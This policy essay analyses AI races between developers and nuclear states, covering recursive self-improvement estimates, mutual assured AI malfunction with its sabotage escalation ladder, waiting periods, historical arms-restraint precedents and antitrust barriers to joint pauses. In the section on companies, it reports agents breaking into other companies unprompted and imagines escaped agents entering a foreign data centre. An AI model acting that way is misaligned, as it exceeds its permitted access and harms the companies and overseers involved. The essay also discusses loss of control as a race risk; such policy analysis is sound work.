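The example assumes that no court can make the leader keep its promises and that a confrontation is worth the damage it would do. If that damage to the follower were worth more than half of everything at stake, it would do better to submit. A war between nuclear powers could easily do that much damage. Nuclear weapons may also keep q from rising very far. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a defender could protect its weapons with decoys, random movements and isolated computers, and that an attacker could never test a perfect first strike under real conditions. If he is right, a state with far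 better AI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear rival.

A company that expects to fall behind can skip safety tests, release a model early or ask its government to restrain the leader, but it can't attack the leader as a state could. It may be able to make a more reliable deal with the leader than a state could, because a court can enforce some promises between companies.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

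*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, in a loop that may speed itself up. It could cause the kind of sudden shift that the commitment problem makes dangerous.

Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart. If AI doubles the speed of research for both, the leader's three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old speed. At ten times the old speed, it equals two and a half years of progress. The follower stays three months behind on the calendar, but the difference between their systems grows as research speeds up. It would grow faster if the leader stopped releasing its best models and the follower had less to copy.

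METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the best outside evidence on how far this has gone, found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes the assessment as finding as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the rate on Anthropic's own capability index at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

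METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but was very unsure of that number. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to twelve times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

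The doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. These problems could mean METR's estimate is too high, but further automation of research could also push the acceleration above that estimate.

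### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. Research can speed up without meeting this condition, so faster research alone is not enough for a runaway process.

Their basic model has two loops. Better algorithms affect how easily researchers find the next improvement, and usually make it harder because researchers find the easy ideas first. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which then helps to find improvements. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Growth accelerates by itself when

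a + bd > 1,

where a is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, b is the effect of AI capability on discovery, and d is the effect of algorithms on capability.

If, for illustration, a is 0.6 and b and d are both 0.5, the sum is 0.85, and growth gradually slows unless the company adds researchers or chips. If AI becomes twice as useful in research and b rises to 1, the sum is 1.1 and growth speeds up by itself. The sum could later fall back below 1 if the company ran short of data or of computing power for experiments, or if people still had to do some essential part of the work.

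By Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that rate would make research 2.4 times as productive, while the loop would need it to become about four times as productive. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, although the gain per point has been rising.

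This is consistent with METR's finding, because AI can double the speed of progress while a company still depends on more chips and people to keep accelerating. The outlook for 2027 is less reassuring, because METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation relies heavily on one company's recent scores, though, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may improve faster at optimising research benchmarks than at broader work.

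In June, Anthropic wrote, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable," according to Scientific American. But a government might still act early if it believed, even wrongly, that self-improvement was about to accelerate.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rivals can deter a sudden bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call the idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

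"Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state has reason to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence whether the bid would succeed or fail. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else. If it lost control, the disaster would spread beyond its borders. A state that tried to pull decisively ahead should therefore expect others to disable its project before it succeeded.

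Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder that begins with spying and covert cyberattacks that degrade training runs, continues with open cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, and ends with physical strikes on data centres. They consider sabotaging an advanced AI system easy enough, compared with building one, that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They want states to make this position more stable by clarifying the ladder in advance, building data centres away from cities and using AI to help with inspections.

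In the earlier example, sabotage is a less damaging way to act early than war. The threat of sabotage works if it deters the leader from causing the sudden shift. But unlike nuclear retaliation, which can follow an attack, sabotage has to happen before the rival's AI project succeeds.

### Would sabotage come in time, and would it work?

A state that relies on MAIM has to see a rival's progress early enough to stop it, and the Anthropic assessment suggests that could be hard. According to Bot Mutiny, METR conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data over eleven weeks, yet still would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. Part of the acceleration appeared only in unreleased models. The technical report on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. A foreign government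 would have even more trouble telling a return of 9 percent from one of 15 percent.

Supporters of MAIM can answer that a rival does not need precise measurements. Large data centres are visible, many employees know roughly what their company is doing, and spies can obtain information that companies redact. That should be enough to detect a large project, but it may not show how much of the project's research AI does, which is what would make the project decisive.

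Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 essay on MAIM is titled *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. A developer with backups could restart an interrupted run, and destroying a data centre would not erase what its researchers had learned. A defender of MAIM could reply that sabotage only has to delay the leader long enough for negotiation. But a follower that is six months behind and delays the leader by two months is still four months behind, and the leader now has a reason to retaliate.

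Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that states can make attacks on their AI facilities less attractive by hardening the facilities, hiding them or making them easier to repair. Each of these would weaken the threat that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on, and hiding facilities would also make progress harder to see.

### Unclear red lines and escalation

Rivals also need to know which activity will provoke an attack, and it can be hard to tell whether a developer has crossed a given line. In its invited *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further in November and thought that a "dramatic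 acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy had apparently been crossed. If people with access to internal data can't easily settle whether an AI company has crossed its own line, two hostile governments may not settle such a question in time either.

One advantage of an unclear line is that a cautious leader will stay well away from it. But a less cautious leader may cross it without knowing, and a frightened rival may wrongly believe the leader has crossed it.

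Escalation is the most serious objection because both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent a decisive shift in power, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. So the threat to attack becomes more believable as the race progresses, while leaders have less time to negotiate or think.

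Covert sabotage is hard to deter because, as Mueller points out, a victim can't credibly threaten to punish an attack if it can't tell who was responsible. A state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that covert attacks had already compromised its systems. Agreeing on an escalation ladder in advance would help with open attacks, but states have little reason to be candid about their covert ones.

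### Threats that companies cannot make

States can threaten sabotage, but companies cannot lawfully do so. A company that broke into a competitor's computers or damaged its data centre would be committing serious crimes, and so would the people who ordered it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI therefore cannot rely on sabotage to deter one another, and have to rely on markets, contracts, courts and governments instead.

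Companies would still own most of the targets. An American developer that hid a sudden advance for commercial reasons might unintentionally alarm Beijing, and it could not negotiate an end to the crisis by itself. Accidents could cause similar confusion. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies without anyone ordering them to. If escaped agents entered a Chinese data centre during a tense period, China would struggle to tell an accident from the start of a sabotage campaign.

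### How the risks of racing interact

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats sabotage and war as part of a larger problem. A state that races to superintelligence risks losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI, and these risks can make one another worse. The paper argues that the United States should put AI safety first and avoid provoking such a race.

Fear of losing reduces the time and money spent on safety, which makes loss of control more likely. The paper quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Secrecy protects a lead, but it also prevents joint safety research and leaves each side guessing about the balance of power. Two states that guess differently may both expect to win a war. Competition could also push states to automate military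 decisions, including nuclear ones, which would leave people less time to correct a mistake.

Officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a preventive war over it, but they are also unlikely to prepare for losing control of it. A convincing demonstration of the danger could therefore make safety work easier but also raise the risk of preventive war during a crisis.

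The paper also criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely and then use part of its lead to work on safety. His plan assumes that China would not attack before the Americans succeeded, and that Washington would actually use the lead that way. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. The paper finds little public evidence that China is already racing to superintelligence, and warns that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

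Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race is more or less dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem because companies and governments cut corners to keep up. The commitment problem supports Brundage on one point, since the same shift in power is more likely to provoke early action when it happens quickly. Kreps is right that uncertainty adds to the danger, but a fast race reduces uncertainty only if the competitors stay open, and racing gives them strong reasons to be secretive.

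### Waiting periods

Slowing the shift addresses the commitment problem more directly than threatening to punish it. On 30 November, the day it disclosed its six-week training delay, Anthropic also promised to wait before using a new frontier model for research meant to improve later models. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the wait lasts 14 days after training and applies to each model that advances the frontier. The rule as described would still let Anthropic use the model to study safety during that time.

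The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommended a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait. In his essay, he listed speed limits on self-improvement among five principles for legislation, which would apply the limits to his competitors too.

A simple calculation shows when such a rule would matter. Suppose research speed depends on the newest AI model that researchers may use. If they must wait two weeks or a few months before using each new model, they work with the model they would otherwise have used that much earlier. The table gives the immediate loss of speed.

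| Waiting period | If AI doubles research speed every year | If AI doubles it every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 15% |
| 60 days | 11% | 50% |
| 90 days | 16% | 65% |

The rule restrains a developer little while progress is fairly slow and most when self-improvement is fastest. The total effect would be larger than the table suggests, because slower research also delays every later model. But 14 days would slow even a very fast self-improvement loop only slightly.

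The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October, or roughly one every six weeks. At that pace, researchers facing a 90-day wait would usually be working with a model at least two generations behind the newest one. If the wait were 14 days, they could use each new model for most of the time before the next one arrived.

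The rule has gaps because Anthropic decides when training has ended and which models advance the frontier. It could divide one big advance into several small ones or use an unfinished version before the waiting period begins. Embedded evaluators could check for this if they saw records of which models the researchers used. Those records would reveal less about training methods than most other evidence, so the rule may be easier to verify than a general promise to slow down.

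If all the developers waited equally long before using their newest models, their order would stay the same, which should make the wait easier for a leader to accept. If only the leader waited, a follower could use its newest model immediately and gain up to 14 days on each generation. That is a small loss for a leader that is a few months ahead, but a 90-day wait could erase its whole lead. A 90-day rule would therefore probably require government action or an understanding among all the leading developers. The leader would still end up stronger, because the wait would slow the shift in power but not prevent it.

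### Sharing the gains

A developer loses less by falling behind if the benefits are shared. In the fast version of the earlier example, suppose the two sides split this year's benefits equally. The follower would wait if it could count on at least 39 percent of all later benefits, but without a guarantee it expects only 10 percent.

Companies can make part of such a guarantee binding. They could exchange shares before one pulled ahead, or sign contracts that gave the follower access to the leader's models at a fixed price. A court could enforce these agreements even if a company's managers later regretted them. However, large exchanges of shares would worry competition authorities, and a claim on the leader's profits gives a follower no control over how the leader uses its AI.

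This lack of control matters more to states. A government might accept a smaller share of the world's income, but it probably wouldn't accept permanent dependence on a rival that could withdraw the benefits at any time. Mueller lists technology sharing as one way to reassure a state that might otherwise attack. To be convincing, the leader would have to hand over something it could not take back, such as chips or a copy of the model itself, but the follower could then misuse it or use it to race.

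Sharing safety research avoids much of this difficulty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. It compares this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Knowledge that makes research faster is harder to share. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly because the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Sharing such details with rivals might narrow the gap between developers, but it would speed up the whole field.

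In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI said it would work out the details in individual agreements, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If rivals believed this promise, a leader could slow down for safety without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it, and OpenAI would not need to rush at the last minute. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to success. It also has more to lose by helping than it did in 2018, because it now has investors who expect a return and it plans to sell shares to the public.

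The trigger for the commitment in OpenAI's charter to stop competing and help another developer may be closer than it once seemed. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its successors without human help. An automated researcher is not necessarily AGI, but two or more companies could soon claim a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. The charter does not specify which of them should then stop and help the others.

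## Historical cases of restraint without a binding treaty

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival is unusual for a company, but rivals have often held back without a binding agreement. Governments have stopped nuclear tests and withdrawn weapons through matching announcements, and some scientists and industries have regulated themselves. Some of these arrangements lasted for decades, while others collapsed or changed very little.

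### Why rivals leave agreements informal

According to *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991), informal agreements are the most common form of international cooperation. Governments can reach them quickly and quietly, without a fight over ratification, and can change or abandon them later. But an informal promise is weaker than a treaty because it is less visible and more ambiguous, so a government stakes less of its reputation on keeping it.

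The United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, but in 1981 the State Department announced that the country would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union didn't either. Because this commitment was informal, President Reagan could more easily keep it while still attacking SALT II in public.

These reasons are plausible, but Koremenos (2014) knew of no systematic test of them. They also apply only partly to companies, which need no legislature to ratify their agreements. Companies in the same country lose more than states do by leaving a promise informal, because a court could enforce a contract between them. But they may have to leave it informal if a written agreement to slow down would break antitrust law (see the section on domestic law).

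### Promises that ask for little

Governments keep most of their international agreements, usually without any threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warn against concluding that punishment is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes than before when most of their rehearsals are cut. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments can likewise choose agreements that are easy to keep.

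Downs and colleagues call an agreement *deep* if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their example, two states with tariffs of 100 percent agree to reduce them, and each punishes cheating by raising its tariff again. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent reduction. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a reduction of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement as the reduction gets larger.

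Several arms agreements look shallow by this standard. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at the numbers each side already had or was building. SALT II let the two arsenals grow by 50 to 70 percent, so Reagan gave up little by observing it.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required more of its members and had more violations. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers each exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about. The treaty's legal force did not make anyone willing to punish violations.

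The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes think states seldom cheat on purpose and more often break agreements because the terms are unclear or they lack the means to comply, so talking usually works better than punishment. Downs and colleagues concede that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts in weapons without provisions for enforcement, but they reply that the Soviet system that would have kept those weapons was disappearing anyway. That may be right, but nobody can observe what a surviving Soviet Union would have done.

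### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. This immediately set off a rush to test. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) reports that President Eisenhower enlarged a series planned for that summer because he thought a pause might follow. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in early November, after the pause was due to begin. Eisenhower chose to overlook the last two, and the moratorium then held for almost three years. An AI developer that expected an agreed pause would have a similar reason to bring its next training run forward.

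At first, most American experts thought seismographs could detect secret underground tests with few or no inspections. By January 1959, new data suggested that reliable detection began at about 20 kilotons rather than 5, so a test as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb might go unnoticed. The United States therefore wanted many more inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept at most three a year.

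American support then weakened, mainly out of fear that the Soviet Union would test secretly, which is how cooperation fails in a stag hunt. In April 1961, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union probably hadn't tested secretly, because getting caught would do it too much political damage. But the next month Robert Komer, a White House adviser, wrote that the main military reason to resume testing was the growing risk of secret Soviet tests, rather than what the United States would learn from its own.

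The Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly, announcing on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb two days later, so it must have prepared while the moratorium was still in force. The United States followed within two weeks, but its tests were so hastily arranged that they had little scientific use. Better seismographs might have preserved American trust, but they couldn't have stopped a government willing to resume testing openly.

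*Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) notes that the Soviet Union justified its decision to leave the agreement by pointing to France, which had begun testing in 1960. Whether or not that was the real reason, testing by a rival outside the agreement gave the Soviet Union an excuse to leave.

In June 1963, President Kennedy promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union didn't. The two governments soon signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to detect.

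### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home most of its short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev made a larger set of promises eight days later. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) reports that a small group of American officials prepared the plan in three weeks, whereas the START treaty on long-range weapons had taken almost a decade to negotiate. Koch's later paper, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, adds that Moscow learned of the plan only hours before the speech.

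The two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, according to the nonprofit NTI, which calls these the deepest nuclear cuts to date. The cuts were less dramatic when compared with what the United States would have done anyway. Koch writes that many naval officers wanted nuclear weapons off their surface ships because the weapons complicated visits to foreign ports. Colin Powell, the country's top military officer, considered nuclear artillery expensive and outdated. Still, the heads of all four services had opposed his proposal to eliminate it a few months earlier, so the military would probably not have made the cuts that autumn without Bush.

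Both leaders also worried that, as the Soviet Union broke up, weapons scattered across its republics might end up under the control of new governments. Neither side could gain much by cheating. Both kept thousands of long-range warheads, so a few hundred hidden nuclear artillery shells wouldn't have changed the balance between them.

In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to cut their short-range nuclear weapons, but neither agreed to inspections. Estimates of the Soviet stockpile that year ran from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. The United States finished its withdrawals in 1992 and its dismantling in 2003. Russia moved the weapons in the other former Soviet republics back to its own territory but released little evidence of what it had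 destroyed, and the State Department publicly questioned its record in 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2015) put Russia's remaining stockpile at between 1,000 and 6,000 warheads. The promises led to large cuts, but 24 years later outsiders still couldn't tell whether Russia had fully kept its promises.

### Who moves first

Bush moved first without a promise from Gorbachev, which was unusual. Bunn and Holloway examined attempts at restraint without treaties from 1953 to 1997. In most of the successful ones, a government offered to take a specific step if its rival took one too, usually after private talks. This condition protected leaders from accusations at home that they were giving something away for nothing.

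Another strategy is *graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*, or GRIT, in which one side announces several friendly steps and takes them even if the other doesn't respond at first. This keeps the two sides from each waiting for the other to slow down. Gorbachev used it in 1988, when he announced that he would cut half a million troops. Bunn and Holloway think this did more for long-term relations than any other case they studied, but Soviet conservatives thought he had given away too much.

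Khrushchev had tried something similar in the 1950s and cut more than two million troops. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda and said the Soviet economy had made them necessary. Rivals may dismiss a developer's pause in the same way if they think the company needed the time anyway.

### A club of nuclear exporters

In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members, now 48 governments, follow common guidelines on what they sell and to whom. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but each government applies them through its own export laws, which bind the companies that make the equipment.

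Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they refuse a sale, and they agree to consult the member that refused before making the same sale themselves. Without such a rule, a cautious exporter would lose business to a less cautious one. Members have set the group's rules aside when a sale mattered enough. Russia sold reactor fuel to India in 2001 over the objections of most other members, and in 2008 the group exempted India from one of its main rules after the United States pressed for it. The group has survived for half a century partly because its members tolerate exceptions that would have ended a stricter agreement.

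### When scientists and companies policed themselves

In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee feared, for example, that someone might create bacteria that antibiotics couldn't kill. No laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium. Seven months later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its research grants.

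This is the most encouraging precedent for a pause in research, but the scientists gave up only some experiments for a few months. Biologists also had little to gain from a secret experiment, since they had to publish to get credit, and publishing would have revealed the breach.

A leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. In 1988, the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. Members reported on their own progress, and in the programme's early years the association neither required outside checks nor expelled anyone for falling short.

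*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government each year, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and industry. Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions are an imperfect measure of a programme that also aimed to prevent accidents, and its codes may have influenced non-members too. Even so, the study gives little reason to think that a code without penalties made its members cleaner.

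After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced teams to inspect every plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how INPO kept its reports confidential but showed chief executives how their plants compared with those of their peers. The operators had good reason to care about one another's safety, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and regulators against them all.

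Peer pressure sometimes needed the backing of a regulator that could close plants. INPO had privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the board that the company's leadership had to change, and the top executives soon left.

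Unlike AI developers, most of INPO's members were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they could share safety lessons without helping a rival. INPO also never asked them to produce less electricity, and a plant with fewer breakdowns could sell more.

### What separates the cases that held

| Case | Parties | What they gave up | How others could check | Gain from a breach | Outcome |
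|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | US, USSR, Britain | All nuclear tests | Remote sensors, weak underground | Better warheads | USSR resumed testing |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | US, USSR | Most short-range weapons | No agreed checks | Small military advantage | Large cuts, Russian record unclear |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 governments, later 48 | Some exports | Shared notices of refused sales | Sales and influence | Continues, with exceptions |
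| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists worldwide | Some experiments | Published results | Scientific credit | Safety rules replaced it |
| Responsible Care | Major US chemical companies | Money for safer practices | Companies' own reports | Lower costs | Members improved more slowly |
| INPO | All US nuclear operators | Money and some independence | Inspections by peers | Lower costs | Continues |

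The arrangements that held either required parties to give up little or had the backing of someone who could punish a breach. The 1991 withdrawals and the recombinant DNA moratorium required little sacrifice. A regulator backed INPO, and national export laws support the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By contrast, the test moratorium required a large sacrifice, and nobody could enforce it. Responsible Care required less, but companies could ignore its requirements without penalty.

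The number of parties seems to have mattered less than the models of competition predict. INPO has held together with dozens of members, while the test moratorium failed with three. These cases are consistent with the models, which apply to rivals with no outside enforcer, because INPO had one.

McDonnell studied three attempts at nuclear cooperation and found that rivals are more likely to cooperate when neither expects the other to gain an advantage, when leaders think in years or decades, and when cheating is hard to hide. All three cases come from the first decades of the Cold War, and he chose them partly because they included both successes and failures.

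The six cases here are also too few to show which of the four conditions matters most, since four conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations. The cases are far from random, because famous ones attract historians and rivals who quietly failed to agree may leave no record. Some successes are hidden too. When the United States removed its missiles from Turkey after the Cuban missile crisis, only a few people knew at the time that this was part of a deal.

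### How frontier AI compares

In the nuclear cases, governments could agree most easily on limits they could check. AI developers could follow the example of the 1963 test ban by limiting new data centres or the size of training runs without restricting less visible research. But underground tests continued after the ban, and AI developers would likewise keep finding better training methods.

The condition that frontier AI meets least well is that cheating should bring only small gains. A biologist in 1974 had to publish an experiment to benefit from it, whereas an AI developer can benefit from a secret model by using it in its own research. Developers may find it easier to give up models they already consider a burden, just as the US Navy was glad to lose its nuclear weapons. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example, but if Downs and colleagues are right, such a decision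 is weak evidence of whether a developer would give up a model it wanted.

An accident at one AI developer could hurt all of them, as Three Mile Island hurt the whole nuclear industry. So far, though, developers have suffered little from one another's accidents, and rivals kept releasing models after the Hugging Face attack. A worse accident might change this, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that it would be unwise to rely on that. Even after the deaths at Bhopal, members of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety program, didn't clean up faster than other companies.

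AI developers also lack an enforcer like the one behind INPO. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic resemble INPO's inspectors, but no regulator is ready to stop a training run if the company ignores them. Congress could create such a regulator for American developers, but restraint between American and Chinese developers would still have to work more like the nuclear agreements. The withdrawals of 1991 are a poor guide to an AI race, because neither side had much to gain by cheating. The test moratorium is a closer comparison, and it ended when one government decided it had more to gain from testing than from restraint.

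## What domestic law and governments can enforce

Even without a treaty, a national government can punish a company that breaks its laws, which OpenAI and Anthropic can't lawfully do to each other. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a developer gains at most 2 by racing instead of pacing. If a regulator imposed a fine worth more than 2 on any developer that raced, each would do better to pace, whatever the other did. If the regulator caught only one breach in four, the fine would have to be more than 8.

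No American regulator can do this yet, and antitrust law may stop the companies from doing it for themselves.

### When a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits (the *rule of reason*). But they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the companies' motives, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is a classic example. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Felstead (2026) argues that a court could put a joint pause in this category because the developers would be agreeing not to make or release products.

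His main example is the coordinated pausing scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. Suppose developer A's new model fails a test for dangerous hacking skills. A stops work on it and its rivals, once notified, stop work on similar models. The developers resume after someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. A can be careful without falling behind because its rivals stop too, but a court might object to the scheme for the same reason.

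The legal risk depends on why the rivals stop.

| Why the rivals stop | Antitrust risk | Weakness as a restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because they have no agreement | Any of them can carry on |
| Each has a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Intermediate | Each must trust the auditor and expect the others to sign |
| They have promised one another to stop | High | They need a way to detect and punish cheating |
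| A statute requires it | Very low | Congress has to pass the statute |

Contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend in court than mutual promises, but one company's failed test would still hold back its competitors' products. Felstead points out that notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

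A safety defence might not work. In 1978, a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the developers. But the companies would have to risk years of litigation to find out. They could face triple damages, class actions, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal agencies don't.

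That risk could prevent a pause that both developers want. In the stag hunt from the first section, a developer that completely trusts its rival gains only 1 by pacing instead of racing, so an expected legal cost above 1 would make even that developer race.

AI developers face less antitrust risk if they show restraint without agreeing to it. US courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy, so if Anthropic delayed a training run and OpenAI read about it and delayed its own, neither would have broken the law. Executives who privately discussed the timing would take a bigger risk. Antitrust law therefore allows the kind of self-enforcing restraint Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which firms respond only to what they observe, but discourages the talks and mutual inspections that could make it more reliable.

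Lehane and Altman have said that OpenAI can work on safety without an antitrust exemption. They may well be right about shared research and testing, which do not limit what anyone sells. But a promise to delay the next model would limit what a developer sells, and Felstead thinks Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against one.

### Ways to make a pause lawful

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause. By June 2026, they had opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several commenters asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. Guidance would reassure companies about federal lawsuits, but it wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

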